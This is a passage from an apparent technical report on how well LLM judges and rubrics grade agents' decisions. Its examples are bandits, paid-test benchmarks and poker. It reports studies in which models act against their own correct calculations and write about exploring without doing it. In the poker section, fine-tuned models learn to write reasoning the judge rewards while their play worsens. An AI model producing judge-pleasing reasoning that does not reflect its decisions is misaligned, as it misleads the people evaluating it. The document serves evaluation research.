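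To test whether the rubric helps, the same model should also score the same answers without the criteria, given only a request to rate each decision from 0 to 10. If these scores agree with expected value just as well, the four criteria have not improved accuracy, though they may still make the scores easier to explain. In a second control, the grader sees the order but not the reasoning trace. If accuracy does not drop, the trace did not contribute to it. Every grader in the comparison should use the same format, because ranking two answers instead of scoring each one may also change accuracy. All graders should finish scoring before seeing the day's demand, which could bias their scores.

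Giving the grader an answer key shows how much of its error comes from not having the solution. *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* gave GPT-4o the reference solution and had it mark answers from 0 to 100. A newsvendor grader with the key would not have to work out that 225 is the best order and could concentrate on whether the trace justifies it. If the key raises the grader's pairwise accuracy on ordinary answers, but the grader no longer distinguishes sound from unsound reasoning on the crossed traces, then it has stopped doing what the rubric was for.

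## Bandits and paid tests: grading how an agent gathers information

A newsvendor who knows the distribution of demand learns nothing useful from today's sales, so an order is worth exactly its expected profit for the day. In many other problems, what an agent does now affects what it will know later. The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. In each round, the agent picks one of several actions, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. Each arm's rewards vary randomly around an average that the agent does not know.

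Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) use "exploration" in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* to mean choices that gather information about the alternatives, even if the short-term result is worse. Exploitation means choosing whatever looks best on the evidence so far. A criterion for grading information gathering has to separate worthwhile exploration from waste, which requires knowing what the information is worth.

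### Two rounds with an unknown arm

Suppose a known arm pays 1 with probability 0.55 and otherwise pays nothing. An unknown arm also pays 1 or nothing, but its probability of paying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If only one round is left, the known arm has an expected value of 0.55 and the unknown arm 0.5, so the agent should choose the known arm.

With two rounds left, an agent that starts with the known arm learns nothing about the other one. It faces the same choice again and makes the same decision, which gives 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.100. An agent that starts with the unknown arm gets 0.5 on average in the first round. If the arm pays, the estimate of its chance rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and the agent should play it again. If it does not pay, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the agent should switch to the known arm. Both results are equally likely, so the total is

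0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108.

The best first action is therefore the one with the lower immediate payoff. It gives up 0.05 in the first round but raises the expected payoff of the second from 0.55 to 0.608. That increase of 0.058 is the expected value of information, and subtracting the 0.05 leaves a net gain of 0.008. All of the benefit comes from the case where the unknown arm yields a reward, because that is the only result that changes the agent's second choice.

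In general, the expected value of information is the expected value of the best choice after the observation, minus the value of the best choice without it. It is zero if no possible result would change the choice, however much the result would change the agent's beliefs. Information has value relative to a decision and the actions it makes possible, an idea that *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) traces to work by Blackwell in 1951.

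| Rounds left | Known arm first | Unknown arm first | Better first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.500 | known |
| 2 | 1.100 | 1.108 | unknown |
| 3 | 1.658 | 1.725 | unknown |

The advantage of exploring grows with the number of rounds in which the agent can use a discovery. With two rounds it is 0.75% of the best value, which would count as a near tie under the 2% threshold from the newsvendor example. With three rounds it is 3.9%. A test of graders should therefore include both problems with several rounds left and final rounds, where exploring is a mistake unless the option explored is also the best immediate choice.

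Realised payoffs are almost useless for checking a grader on this problem. An agent that starts with the unknown arm and plays correctly ends up with nothing 22.5% of the time, compared with 20.25% for an agent that plays the known arm twice. It would take about 60,000 plays of each opening for the difference between their expected payoffs to reach twice its standard error. Similarly, with 10 or 20 runs of 100 rounds each, Krishnamurthy and colleagues could not separate successful methods from unsuccessful ones by rewards alone, so they counted signs of failure, such as runs in which a model never returned to the best arm after a certain round.

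### Exact values and the UCB rule

Dynamic programming gives exact values for small bandits, including those in the table above. The agent's information set reduces to the number of successes and failures on each arm, plus the number of rounds left. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of arms and rounds. With five unknown arms and 100 rounds, there are more than 40 trillion possible combinations of successes and failures.

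The mathematician John Gittins found a shortcut for bandits whose arms are independent and whose future payoffs lose a constant fraction of their value each round. The agent computes a number for each arm separately, now called its Gittins index, and plays the arm with the highest. An arm's index is the guaranteed payoff per round at which the agent would be indifferent between taking the guarantee permanently and trying the arm first, with the option of taking the guarantee later. The comparable break-even point in the two-round example is 0.556, and the agent should try the unknown arm first if the known arm's chance is below that. The break-even point is 0.5 with one round left and 0.591 with three.

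The index identifies the best arm but does not measure how much the agent loses by choosing another, so regret takes further calculation. The index also does not always identify the best arm when the number of rounds is fixed, as it is in most tests of language models.

Studies of language models more often use UCB, short for upper confidence bound. This rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average payoff and plays the arm with the highest total:

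index = average payoff so far + C × √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the agent has played that arm, and C is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. An arm that the agent has never tried has an infinite index, so UCB tries every arm once before it repeats any. The rule is easy to compute and has good theoretical guarantees over long runs, but it does not calculate the expected value of an action in a particular problem.

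The choice of C shows why this matters. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a five-armed bandit after 20 rounds. The indices below come from applying the formula to that example with C = 0.5, the paper's value, and with C = √2, a common textbook choice.

| Times played | Average payoff | Index with C = 0.5 | Index with C = √2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.249 | 0.62 | 2.20 |
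| 2 | 0.281 | 0.89 | 2.01 |
| 7 | 0.790 | 1.12 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 0.279 | 0.78 | 1.69 |
| 7 | 1.015 | 1.34 | 1.94 |

UCB plays the arm with the best average when the constant is smaller and the arm with the worst average when it is larger. A study that labels every departure from UCB as an error would therefore label the same action correct or incorrect depending on a constant that is not part of the problem.

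UCB also ignores how many rounds remain, so it adds a bonus for uncertainty even in the last round, when information has no further use. Chen and colleagues compared it with a greedy rule, which always plays the arm with the best average so far. After 50 rounds, both had earned an average of 0.91 per round. After 300 rounds, UCB was slightly ahead, at 1.04 to 1.01. The greedy rule never played the best arm again after round 50 in 25% of runs, compared with 3.1% for UCB. Chen and colleagues also trained small language models to copy UCB, and these matched or slightly beat it, partly by exploring less.

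UCB is therefore a reasonable reference policy for long runs, but matching its choices isn't the same as having low regret. A study could still compute the value of each action by assuming that play continues by UCB. The studies below mostly compare choices, which shows whether an agent behaved like UCB but not how much expected reward it lost by choosing differently.

### Correct calculations and greedy choices

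An agent can write the right calculation in its trace and still take a different action from the one it supports. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. They told it to write out the UCB algorithm, compute the value of every button in a bandit, and then act on the result. The model played 64 bandits for 50 rounds each.

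A program then recomputed the UCB values from the model's actual history. It counted a written rationale as correct if the button with the highest value in the rationale also had the highest recomputed value. The values themselves did not have to match, because the model struggled with logarithms and square roots. An action was "optimal" if it had the highest UCB value of all the buttons, and "greedy" if it had the highest value only among buttons the model had already tried.

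Schmied and colleagues report that 87% of the rationales were correct, and they put greedy actions at 58% and optimal ones at 21%. The paper also gives 89% for correct rationales in an appendix and 64% for greedy actions in the introduction. It is unclear what the 58% and 21% are shares of. The text presents them as shares of the actions with correct rationales, but a caption describes 87% as the sum of a row that appears to include them. In that case they are shares of all actions, and the shares among correct rationales are 67% and 24%. On either reading, when the model had calculated correctly, it chose the greedy action more than twice as often as the one UCB recommended.

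In one response, the model had played two buttons, blue and green. It gave them values of 1.17 and 1.47 and gave every other button a value of infinity, adding, "We'll explore these later". But it then named green as the button with the highest value and pressed it. It also made arithmetic errors. For example, it gave the average of the seven green rewards it listed as 0.92, but the correct average is 0.79.

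A grader that checks for the right formula and the right quantities could give this response a high mark for information. The reasoning criterion should catch the fault, because infinity is more than 1.47 and the action does not follow from the calculation. This mismatch is visible in the response, so the grader needs no information about the model's internal workings to find it, but it does need an explicit instruction to check the action against the calculation.

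It is harder to say whether the greedy choices were bad decisions. The prompt included an instruction to follow UCB, so the model disobeyed it by choosing greedily, whatever the buttons were worth. In a separate comparison with 20 arms and an ordinary prompt, however, the two larger Gemma models had lower total regret than UCB after 50 rounds. Schmied and colleagues call this an artefact of the short run, but the whole task was 50 rounds long, and the goal was to earn as much as possible within them. UCB spends the first 20 of those rounds trying each arm once.

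Deb and Krishnan raise the related objection that probes of single decisions can show that a model failed to act on a correct belief, but not how much the belief was worth. A count of mismatches gives a trivial departure the same weight as one that loses a lot of value.

Still, there is good evidence that exploration was the weak point. With 10 arms, the 27-billion-parameter model tried only about 6.5 of them on average and had mostly stopped trying new ones after ten rounds. When Schmied and colleagues made the agent begin by trying every arm, the same model performed nearly as well as UCB, so it could choose well among arms it had evidence about.

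Gemma 2 is now an old model, and the size of the gap between reasoning and action depends heavily on the model. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the probe with three arms and two 7-billion-parameter models. Qwen 2.5 reasoned correctly in 13.7% of steps and took the corresponding action in 41.6% of those. A version trained to read scientific papers more efficiently reached 16.5% and 50.3%. For models like these, a criterion that checks the calculation would already reject most traces, and the mismatch between calculation and action would account for a smaller share of the failures.

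*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) also found early commitment. Over 50 rounds, agents chose which of two peers to delegate work to. They tended to settle on one within the first few rounds and stay with it, and in many runs it was the worse peer. UCB usually settled on the better peer after some exploration.

### Intentions to explore

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a model judge in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. They asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to plan experiments in chemistry, biology and materials science. The five models chose a batch of combinations to test, such as a ligand, base, solvent, temperature and concentration for a chemical reaction. They then saw the measured results, taken from existing datasets, and chose the next batch. Each campaign had ten batches and 30 to 100 experiments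 in total.

GPT-5-mini read the reasoning traces. In one task, it listed the hypotheses in each trace and classified them, for instance as reasons to exploit a promising option or explore an untested one. It found exploratory hypotheses in 92% of the 11,081 traces. The models also acted on what they wrote, at least loosely, since 94% of the exploratory hypotheses mentioned at least one option that then appeared in the batch.

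In a separate task, the judge gave each trace a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly it intended to explore. Akke and colleagues compared these scores with three measures of the choices themselves:

- Novelty is the share of a candidate's components that differ from those of the most similar candidate already tested.
- Rarity is high when a candidate's components have seldom appeared in earlier tests.
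- Coverage gain is the increase in the share of all available options that the model has tried at least once.

Akke and colleagues corrected for the stage of the campaign, because new options are easier to find early on. For models that reasoned without a tool, the correlation between intent and action was about zero for novelty and rarity and only weakly positive for coverage gain. The models wrote about exploring and picked some options for that purpose, but their batches stayed close to experiments they had already seen. Akke and colleagues call this a gap in competence rather than a failure to act on an intention, since the models did try to carry out what they wrote.

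Two interventions support that account. Telling the models to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty left the three exploration measures unchanged, but giving them a statistical tool that estimates uncertainty made all three correlations positive. If the models had simply lacked the intention to explore, one would expect the instruction to help.

The intent score is a weak point. GPT-5-mini's scores correlated at 0.83 with those of Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.71 with those of a small Qwen model, so different judges scored the traces similarly. But GPT-5-mini's scores correlated at only 0.24 with the number of exploratory hypotheses it found in the same traces. If the score is a noisy measure of intent, the noise will weaken its correlation with behaviour. The score can't be all noise, because the same kind of score did track the choices of models that had the tool.

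Novelty, rarity and coverage gain are proxies for exploration, not expected values. A combination can be novel because chemists have good reason not to test it. When good candidates lie close together, staying near the best result so far may be the right policy. Akke and colleagues do not claim that their statistical reference is optimal. When they removed the list of past results from the prompt, agents with the tool explored more, but the quality of their discoveries did not reliably change. The study shows that an agent's statements about exploration are weak evidence of how varied its choices were, but it does not show which choices were mistakes.

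In one of the reactions, the best ligand, CgMe-PPh, is rarely mentioned in the literature, while X-Phos is well known. GPT-5.4 chose CgMe-PPh in 5.6% of its selections when the prompt gave the real names, and in 48.5% when the names and chemistry were disguised. In the named version, it often wrote that CgMe-PPh "may be high-value exploration target" and then left it out. Nobody could have known in advance that this ligand was the best of the twelve, so the fact that it turned out best doesn't show that leaving it out was a bad decision. But a grader that gives credit for identifying an uncertain option would make the mistake of rewarding the remark even though no experiment followed.

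If 92% of traces mention exploration, a criterion that asks for such a mention will give nearly everyone the same mark.

### Tests that cost more than they save

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) provides exact values for information decisions. Its benchmark has 324 scenarios in which a language model works with imperfect partners and decides, at each of three stages, whether to delegate work, check it, help the partner or take over. The prompt gives every relevant probability and cost, so Chu and Huang could calculate the values by listing all possible actions and results and working backwards from the end. The complete set contains 10,652 decision points and 43,086 available actions.

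Because these values are costs, V(h) is now the lowest Q(h,a), and the regret formula changes sign:

g = Q(h,a) − V(h).

The reference policy is exactly optimal.

One scenario has three jobs, and the first and third are of the same kind. For each job, the agent can delegate to a partner or pay for a backup that always succeeds but reveals nothing about the partner. A software change may alter the partner's ability between the first and third jobs. A failure on the third job costs 12, and its backup costs 3.5. If the partner succeeds at the first job, its chance of success at the third is 0.735, so delegating the third job costs 12 × 0.265 = 3.18 on average, less than the backup. If the partner fails at the first job, the chance is 0.51 and delegating costs 5.88 on average, so the backup is better. Observing the partner on the first job is useful because the result changes the decision on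 the third. Over all three jobs, the expected cost is 6.63 if the agent starts by delegating and 7.54 if it starts with the backup.

If the backup for the third job cost 6 instead of 3.5, the agent should delegate whether the first result was a success or a failure. The information from that result would then be worth nothing, even though it would still shift the chance of success between 0.735 and 0.51, a large change in belief.

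Chu and Huang tested seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 scenarios (96.9%). The weakest model by this measure, Qwen3.8 27B, did so in 56.5%. So a current model can make nearly optimal decisions about information, at least when the prompt states all the rules.

The other six models often bought tests they did not need. In 74 scenarios, the agent could pay to test one of two partners before a possible replacement of one of them. Testing was a mistake in 32 of these scenarios, but the seven models bought a test in 108 of the 224 decisions they made there. In 61 of those 108 cases, the test would have had no value even if it were free, because no result could have reduced later costs. The models made the opposite mistake much less often, skipping the test in 21 of 294 decisions across the 42 scenarios where it was worthwhile.

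All but one of the needless tests were of the partner who was certain to stay. A plausible reason is that the result would still apply later, whereas the other partner might be replaced, which would make a test of that partner obsolete. But even a lasting result is worth buying only if it can improve a decision by enough to cover the fee.

In one case, an archive team could pay 0.30 to test a junior source. Without the test, the expected total cost was 10.009. With it, the cost was 10.262, including the fee. The test therefore reduced later costs by

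10.009 − (10.262 − 0.30) = 0.046 (after rounding to two significant figures, using the unrounded costs)

and the fee was about six and a half times the benefit. The regret was 0.254. Sol skipped the test and the other six models bought it. Gemini 3.8 Flash then saw a successful result and made the best choice at every later stage, so nothing in the rest of the record would have revealed the mistake.

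### What a criterion that rewards more information would credit

Chu and Huang used no rubric grader, and their prompts asked only for an action, not for reasons, so the following is an inference from their counts. Suppose the information criterion reads, "The agent gathered relevant information and reduced uncertainty before acting." All 108 needless tests bear on a partner's reliability, which is relevant to the task, so a grader could easily credit every one. The archive test would score well because it looks like a careful check on a junior source.

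The number of tests each model bought shows what this criterion would result in. Each total below is the number of needless tests plus the number of times the model bought the best available test when testing was worthwhile. The totals leave out a few other errors, at most four per model in the scenarios where testing was worthwhile, some of which may have been tests of the wrong partner.

| Model | Tests bought | Needless tests | Best first choices, out of 74 |
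|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67 | 29 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64 | 26 | 44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51 | 21 | 41 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 49 | 13 | 55 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 47 | 14 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 0 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41 | 5 | 58 |

A criterion that gave one point per test would rank Claude Sonnet 5 first, although that model tied for the fewest correct decisions. It would rank Sol, which made no mistakes here, sixth or last. The ranking is nearly reversed because most errors in this group came from buying too many tests. In scenarios where models explored too little, as Gemma 2 did, the same criterion would look much better. A criterion can therefore agree well with expected value on a bandit and still agree poorly on paid tests.

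The criterion would also miss information that comes from ordinary work. In 15 other scenarios, the best first action had a higher immediate cost but revealed more about a partner. In one of them, the agent can reserve the routes suggested by two advisers or use only one. Reserving both costs 1.837 on average in the first stage, but reveals only whether at least one route worked. Using a single adviser's route costs 1.860 and shows whether that adviser was right. The single route costs 0.023 more at first but reduces later costs by about 0.624, so the totals are 8.681 for one route and 9.282 for both.

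Sonnet chose the option with the lower immediate cost in 14 of these 15 scenarios. When seven of the same problems offered the information as an explicit audit, it bought the audit in all seven, but it made the best choice in none of the ordinary versions of those problems. A grader that looks for steps labelled "test" or "check" would conclude that Sonnet gathers information diligently, even though the action values show that it recognises the value of information mainly when the option is labelled as a test or audit.

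### Rewording the information criterion

The Strategic Decisions Group's scale already has a better standard, since it weighs further information against the resources needed to get it. A criterion based on it could read: "The agent sought an observation when it expected the resulting improvement in later choices to exceed the observation's cost, and otherwise acted on what it had. Count information from ordinary actions as well as from explicit tests. Give no credit for an observation that could not have changed a later choice."

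The cases in this section show where the two wordings give different results. In the table, the benefit is the expected improvement in later payoffs or costs, and the cost is what the agent gives up immediately.

| Action | Benefit | Cost | "Gathered more" | Reworded criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try the unknown arm with two rounds left | 0.058 | 0.05 | credit | credit |
| Try the unknown arm with one round left | 0 | 0.05 | credit | no credit |
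| Test the archive's junior source | 0.046 | 0.30 | credit | no credit |
| Use one adviser's route to learn more | 0.624 | 0.023 | probably no credit | credit |

Agents already use rules of this form. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh the expected gain from asking a user a question against the user's effort to answer it. Across four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives. The controller in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) estimates how much each possible test would reduce the cost of later tasks, subtracts the price of the test, and stops testing when no test has a positive net value. It evaluates one test at a time, so it can undervalue a test that is useful only in combination with another.

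A grader cannot always do this calculation, but it can require the agent to state in its trace which later choice the result might change, how likely such a result is, and roughly how much the change would save. "This will tell us more about the partner" includes none of this. An honest attempt at an estimate would probably have been enough to reject the archive test, since the benefit would have to be more than six times larger to justify the fee.

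The grader should also judge a test before seeing its result. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) distinguishes the value of information before anyone has seen it from its value afterwards, and notes that an evaluator who has seen it will use the value afterwards. In the two-round bandit, trying the unknown arm looks worth 0.117 in the second round if the arm gives a reward and nothing if it doesn't. In both cases, the decision should be judged on its value beforehand, which is 0.058. Cutting the trace off just before the result prevents this form of outcome bias.

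An information mark based only on the accuracy of the agent's beliefs would miss some bad decisions. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence. Of the 396 decisions they could compare directly, 18 went from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. Most were already right, which left little room for improvement, but the 10 new mistakes show that a model can have the exact probabilities and still choose badly.

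The reworded criterion may be harder to apply because the grader has to estimate the value of information. Six of the seven models bought the archive test, so a grader built on one of them might well approve of the purchase. Chu and Huang's scenarios could show whether this happens if the agents also wrote down their reasons. An evaluator would have the same grader mark each trace under both wordings, then compare the marks with the exact regret of the test decision. The newsvendor control, which changes a cost while keeping the trace fixed, also works here. If the archive test's fee falls from 0.30 to 0.03, the test is worth buying, and a grader that applies the reworded criterion properly should raise its mark.

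## Poker: reasoning scores beside solver play

Poker opponents, unlike a seller's customers, can study a player's habits and change their behavior to exploit them, so the value of an action depends on how the other player plays. A player whose actions each look correct can still lose heavily to an opponent who notices the pattern. Dai and colleagues also used poker to compare a model judge's scores for reasoning with the chips that the same models won and lost.

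### What a call is worth

The river is the last betting round in Texas Hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Each player has two private cards, and all five shared cards are face up. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the opponent bets 50. A player who calls pays 50 to win the 150 now in the pot. Equity is the player's chance of winning if both hands go to a showdown, with a tie counting as half. If equity is e, then

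value of calling = 150e − 50(1 − e) = 200e − 50.

Folding is worth 0, because the chips already in the pot are no longer the player's. Calling therefore breaks even at an equity equal to the pot odds, which are the call divided by the pot including the call, or 50 / (150 + 50) = 25%.

Anyone at the table can calculate the pot odds. Equity is harder to calculate because it depends on which hands the opponent would bet. Suppose the opponent would bet 30 strong hands here, all hands are equally likely, and the player's hand beats every bluff but loses to every strong hand.

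| Bluffs the opponent would also bet | Caller's equity | Value of calling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.3% | −21.4 |
| 10 | 25% | 0 |
| 20 | 40% | +30 |

The cards, the pot and the bet are the same in each row, yet calling is a clear mistake in the first and clearly right in the last. In poker, a reference policy has to specify how the opponent plays as well as how the agent will act later in the hand, whereas in the inventory and bandit problems it only had to specify the agent's later actions.

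The usual choice is an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies, one for each player, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees at least its equilibrium result on average against any opponent. Poker players call equilibrium play "game theory optimal" and call the programs that compute it solvers. For the river bet, the equilibrium ratio is ten bluffs to thirty strong hands. With fewer bluffs, the player facing the bet could safely fold, and with more, that player could call at a profit.

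### The queen in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is played with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. They then play one round of betting, with bets of one chip, and the higher card wins if nobody folds.

Suppose the first player bets and the second player holds the queen. Counting from the start of the hand, folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king. In any equilibrium where the first player bets at all, that player bets the king three times as often as the jack, so the average result of calling is

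0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 2 = −1.

Calling and folding are both worth −1, so both have zero regret. How often the second player does each still matters. In equilibrium, the second player calls one bet in three with a queen. The table gives the second player's average result over all hands if this frequency changes and the rest of the strategy stays at equilibrium.

| The queen calls | Against an equilibrium opponent | Against the best counter-strategy |
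|---|---|---|
| never | +0.056 | −0.111 |
| one time in three | +0.056 | +0.056 |
| always | +0.056 | −0.056 |

The first player should bet every jack and check every king against an opponent who never calls with the queen, and should check every jack and bet every king against one who always calls. Against this play, either habit makes the second player lose on average instead of win. A strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does against the opponent best placed to beat it than it does at equilibrium. Here it is 0.167 chips per hand for never calling and 0.111 for always calling.

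*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. An expected-value mistake is an action that equilibrium play never uses and that loses value even against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is using an action that belongs to equilibrium play too often or too rarely. Rock-paper-scissors has only frequency mistakes. A player who always chooses rock breaks even against an opponent who picks at random, but loses every round to one who notices the pattern and plays paper.

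A single action should therefore be judged by its regret against a stated opponent strategy, and a whole policy by its exploitability, which requires the frequency of each action. A grader that reads one trace ending in "fold" cannot tell whether the agent folds the queen two times in three or every time. Two actions that an equilibrium mixes have equal value, so they count as ties. Billings and Kan point out in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions* that an objectively best move is well defined in backgammon but usually not in games with hidden information.

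### Which versions of poker have exact answers

How good the standard can be depends on the size of the game.

| Game | Description | Available standard |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 3 cards, one betting round | exact formula |
| Leduc Hold'em | 6 cards, one of them shared, two betting rounds | solver, as precise as needed |
| Two-player limit Texas Hold'em | 52 cards, fixed bet sizes | solved for practical purposes |
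| Two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em | 52 cards, any bet size | approximation |

*Poker AI* (Pinheiro, 2026) reports that a program called Cepheus "essentially solved" the two-player limit game. The no-limit game tree has more than 10¹⁶⁴ positions, and nobody has solved it. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) uses a commercial solver that approximates an equilibrium to within 0.3% of the pot. Exact calculation is still possible for small parts of the no-limit game, and the same paper computes exact exploitability for two complete river endgames with two bet sizes.

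Leduc poker would be ideal for a study of graders because it is large enough to involve bluffing and changes of plan but small enough to compute precise action values. Dai and colleagues used it, but they measured only the chips won or lost.

### How the judge scored poker reasoning

Dai and colleagues had eight language models play Leduc and limit Hold'em against four conventional programs. The strongest opponent in Leduc was CFR+, a solver that repeatedly plays against itself and shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better. Its average strategy converges on an equilibrium. Each match was 50 games, followed by the same 50 with the seats swapped.

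The judge was GPT-4.1-mini. For five of the models, it read 20 reasoning traces per model and gave three scores from 0 to 2:

- Heuristic reasoning is 0 for pure intuition ("I have a face card") and 2 for reasoning based mainly on principles such as pot odds, equity or equilibrium. A high score therefore means *less* reliance on heuristics.
- Factual alignment is 0 for major errors about the cards, the probabilities or the rules, and 2 for none.
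- Action-reasoning consistency is 0 if the reasoning points to one action and the model takes another, and 2 if they clearly match.

Factual alignment covers part of the rubric's information criterion, and the other two scores cover parts of its reasoning criterion. The remaining criteria, frame and alternatives, have no scores of their own.

These are the results in Leduc:

| Model | Heuristic reasoning | Factual alignment | Consistency | Chips against CFR+ |
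|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.53 | −114 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 | −68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.78 | −25 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.87 | −24 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 | −8 |

The models rank in the same order by the average of their three scores as by chips, so the two rankings agree on all ten pairs of models. In limit Hold'em, the rankings agree on only six of the ten pairs. Qwen2.5-72B lost 57.5 chips to the strongest program in that game, while GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini lost 205 and 117 despite slightly higher average scores.

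Even the perfect match in Leduc is weak evidence that the judge recognises good decisions. Larger and newer models tend to both write and play better, so any sensible measure of general ability might produce the same ranking. A better test holds the base model fixed and changes how it reasons.

### Better scores and worse play

Dai and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Most began by copying about 5,000 worked examples, in which CFR+ chose the action and GPT-5-mini wrote an explanation in a professional style. Some then learned by playing against copies of themselves, with only the result of each game as feedback. Others received a reward for each action based on a solver's assessment. One version, ToolPoker, learned to consult a solver while playing. The solver provided the recommended action, equities, and the likely hands of both players. For comparison, the team adapted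 ReTool, an earlier method for teaching tool use.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Heuristic reasoning | Factual alignment | Consistency | Chips against CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 | −68.5 |
| Solver-based rewards only | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.64 | −55 |
| Copying, then self-play | 1.89 | 0.88 | 1.66 | −103.5 |
| Copying, then solver-based rewards | 1.93 | 1.06 | 1.86 | −34 |
| ToolPoker without its reward for matching the solver's action | 1.89 | 1.08 | 1.45 | −54.5 |
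| ReTool | 1.84 | 1.65 | 1.88 | −8 |
| ToolPoker | 1.96 | 1.95 | 1.91 | −3 |

The third row raises the most concern about rubric grading. Copying followed by self-play roughly doubled the heuristic-reasoning score, from 0.95 to 1.89, while the result against CFR+ fell from −68.5 to −103.5. Factual alignment barely changed. A grader that mostly weighted principled reasoning would have scored the worse player higher.

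ToolPoker improved both the reasoning scores and the play, but it could take its action straight from the solver, so its success does not show that better reasoning led to better actions. The fifth row helps separate reasoning from play. Without the reward for matching the solver's action, the model lost 51.5 more chips, but its heuristic-reasoning score fell only from 1.96 to 1.89. Factual alignment fell much further, to 1.08.

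The seven versions in the table form 21 pairs. Factual alignment orders 19 of these pairs the same way as the chips (90%), consistency orders 16 (76%), and heuristic reasoning orders 14 and ties on one (69%, counting the tie as half). These percentages are only suggestive, because all seven versions are variants of one small model and some of the differences in chips are trivial. They do fit the idea that checking facts is more informative about a decision than checking whether its explanation uses the right concepts.

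One printed trace shows that a model can use the right concepts and still get the facts wrong. After training with imitation and solver-based rewards, Qwen2.5-7B held a queen with a king on the table. The prompt listed fold, check and raise as the legal actions. The model wrote that "CFR equilibrium prescribes calling here with probability 1.0" and cited regret tables that nobody had given it. Calling was illegal because nobody had bet.

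### Did the judge measure reasoning or training style?

Both versions that did not copy the worked examples have heuristic-reasoning scores below 1, while all five that did copy them score at least 1.84, whatever happened afterwards. We would expect this split if the score mainly detects the style of the examples.

The way the team built the examples makes this explanation more likely. The prompt for writing them asked for eight numbered steps, including ranges of possible hands, equity and the mixture of actions at equilibrium, which are the things the judge looks for. Dai and colleagues then used the same three scores to filter out weak examples. High scores on the new traces therefore partly show that the model learned to write what the judge had already approved. (Training directly against a judge's score raises the same problem in a stronger form.)

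The scores also have little human support. The paper reports high agreement with human judgement, but the check in its appendix used 20 traces that GPT-5 had produced in a professional style, and the judge gave all of them the maximum score of 2 on all three criteria. A judge that gave every trace a 2 would also pass this check. The team had earlier marked a small set of good, medium and poor traces by hand and revised the instructions until the judge reproduced those marks. This calibration is useful, but it does not show how often the judge agrees with people on new traces. The comparison with a second judge, GPT-5, does not show this either. GPT-5's scores came within 0.04 of GPT-4.1-mini's, but only on traces from ToolPoker, where nearly all scores were close to 2.

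Two printed examples suggest that the categories are hard to apply even for people. The paper describes Qwen2.5-3B as correctly deciding to fold a weak hand and then raising. In the printed trace, however, the model labels a ten and a two of different suits "a suited connector" (two cards of the same suit and adjacent rank), concludes that a raise is best, and raises. The raise is consistent with that reasoning, which contains a gross factual error. GPT-4o writes that "the optimal GTO decision is to call and see the flop" and then folds. The paper lists that trace under heuristic reasoning and factual misunderstanding, although it is the clearer case of an action contradicting the stated decision.

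GPT-4o's fold was also a bad decision. The model held a king and a ten and could stay in by adding one chip to a pot of three, so it needed 25% equity to break even. An equity calculator estimated the hand's equity at about 60%. The comparison is inexact because more betting would follow, but the margin is large.

A program could do some of the judge's consistency checking. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, a 2026 study of poker agents, includes a prompt that makes the agent write its equity, the pot odds, the rule it is applying and its decision on four labelled lines. The researchers can then check the lines against each other and against a simulated estimate of equity. If an agent writes 30% for equity, 25% for pot odds, "call when equity exceeds pot odds" for the rule and "fold" for the decision, a program can find the contradiction without a judge.

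### What the chip counts can support

The chip totals are realised outcomes, so they include luck. Suppose the result of one Leduc game has a standard deviation of 4 chips. The total over 100 independent games would then have a standard deviation of 40, and the difference between two such totals would have one of 57. The drop from −68.5 to −103.5 is 35 chips, which is less than one standard deviation. Swapping seats on the same deals removes some of the luck, but probably not enough to make one match conclusive.

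The other matches make the decline more credible. After copying and self-play, the model did worse than the original against all seven opponents that both versions faced, although these results may share some luck if the matches used the same deals. The rise in the heuristic-reasoning score is too large for the choice of 20 traces to explain. The score therefore doubled without any sign of better play, and there is reason to suspect that play got worse.

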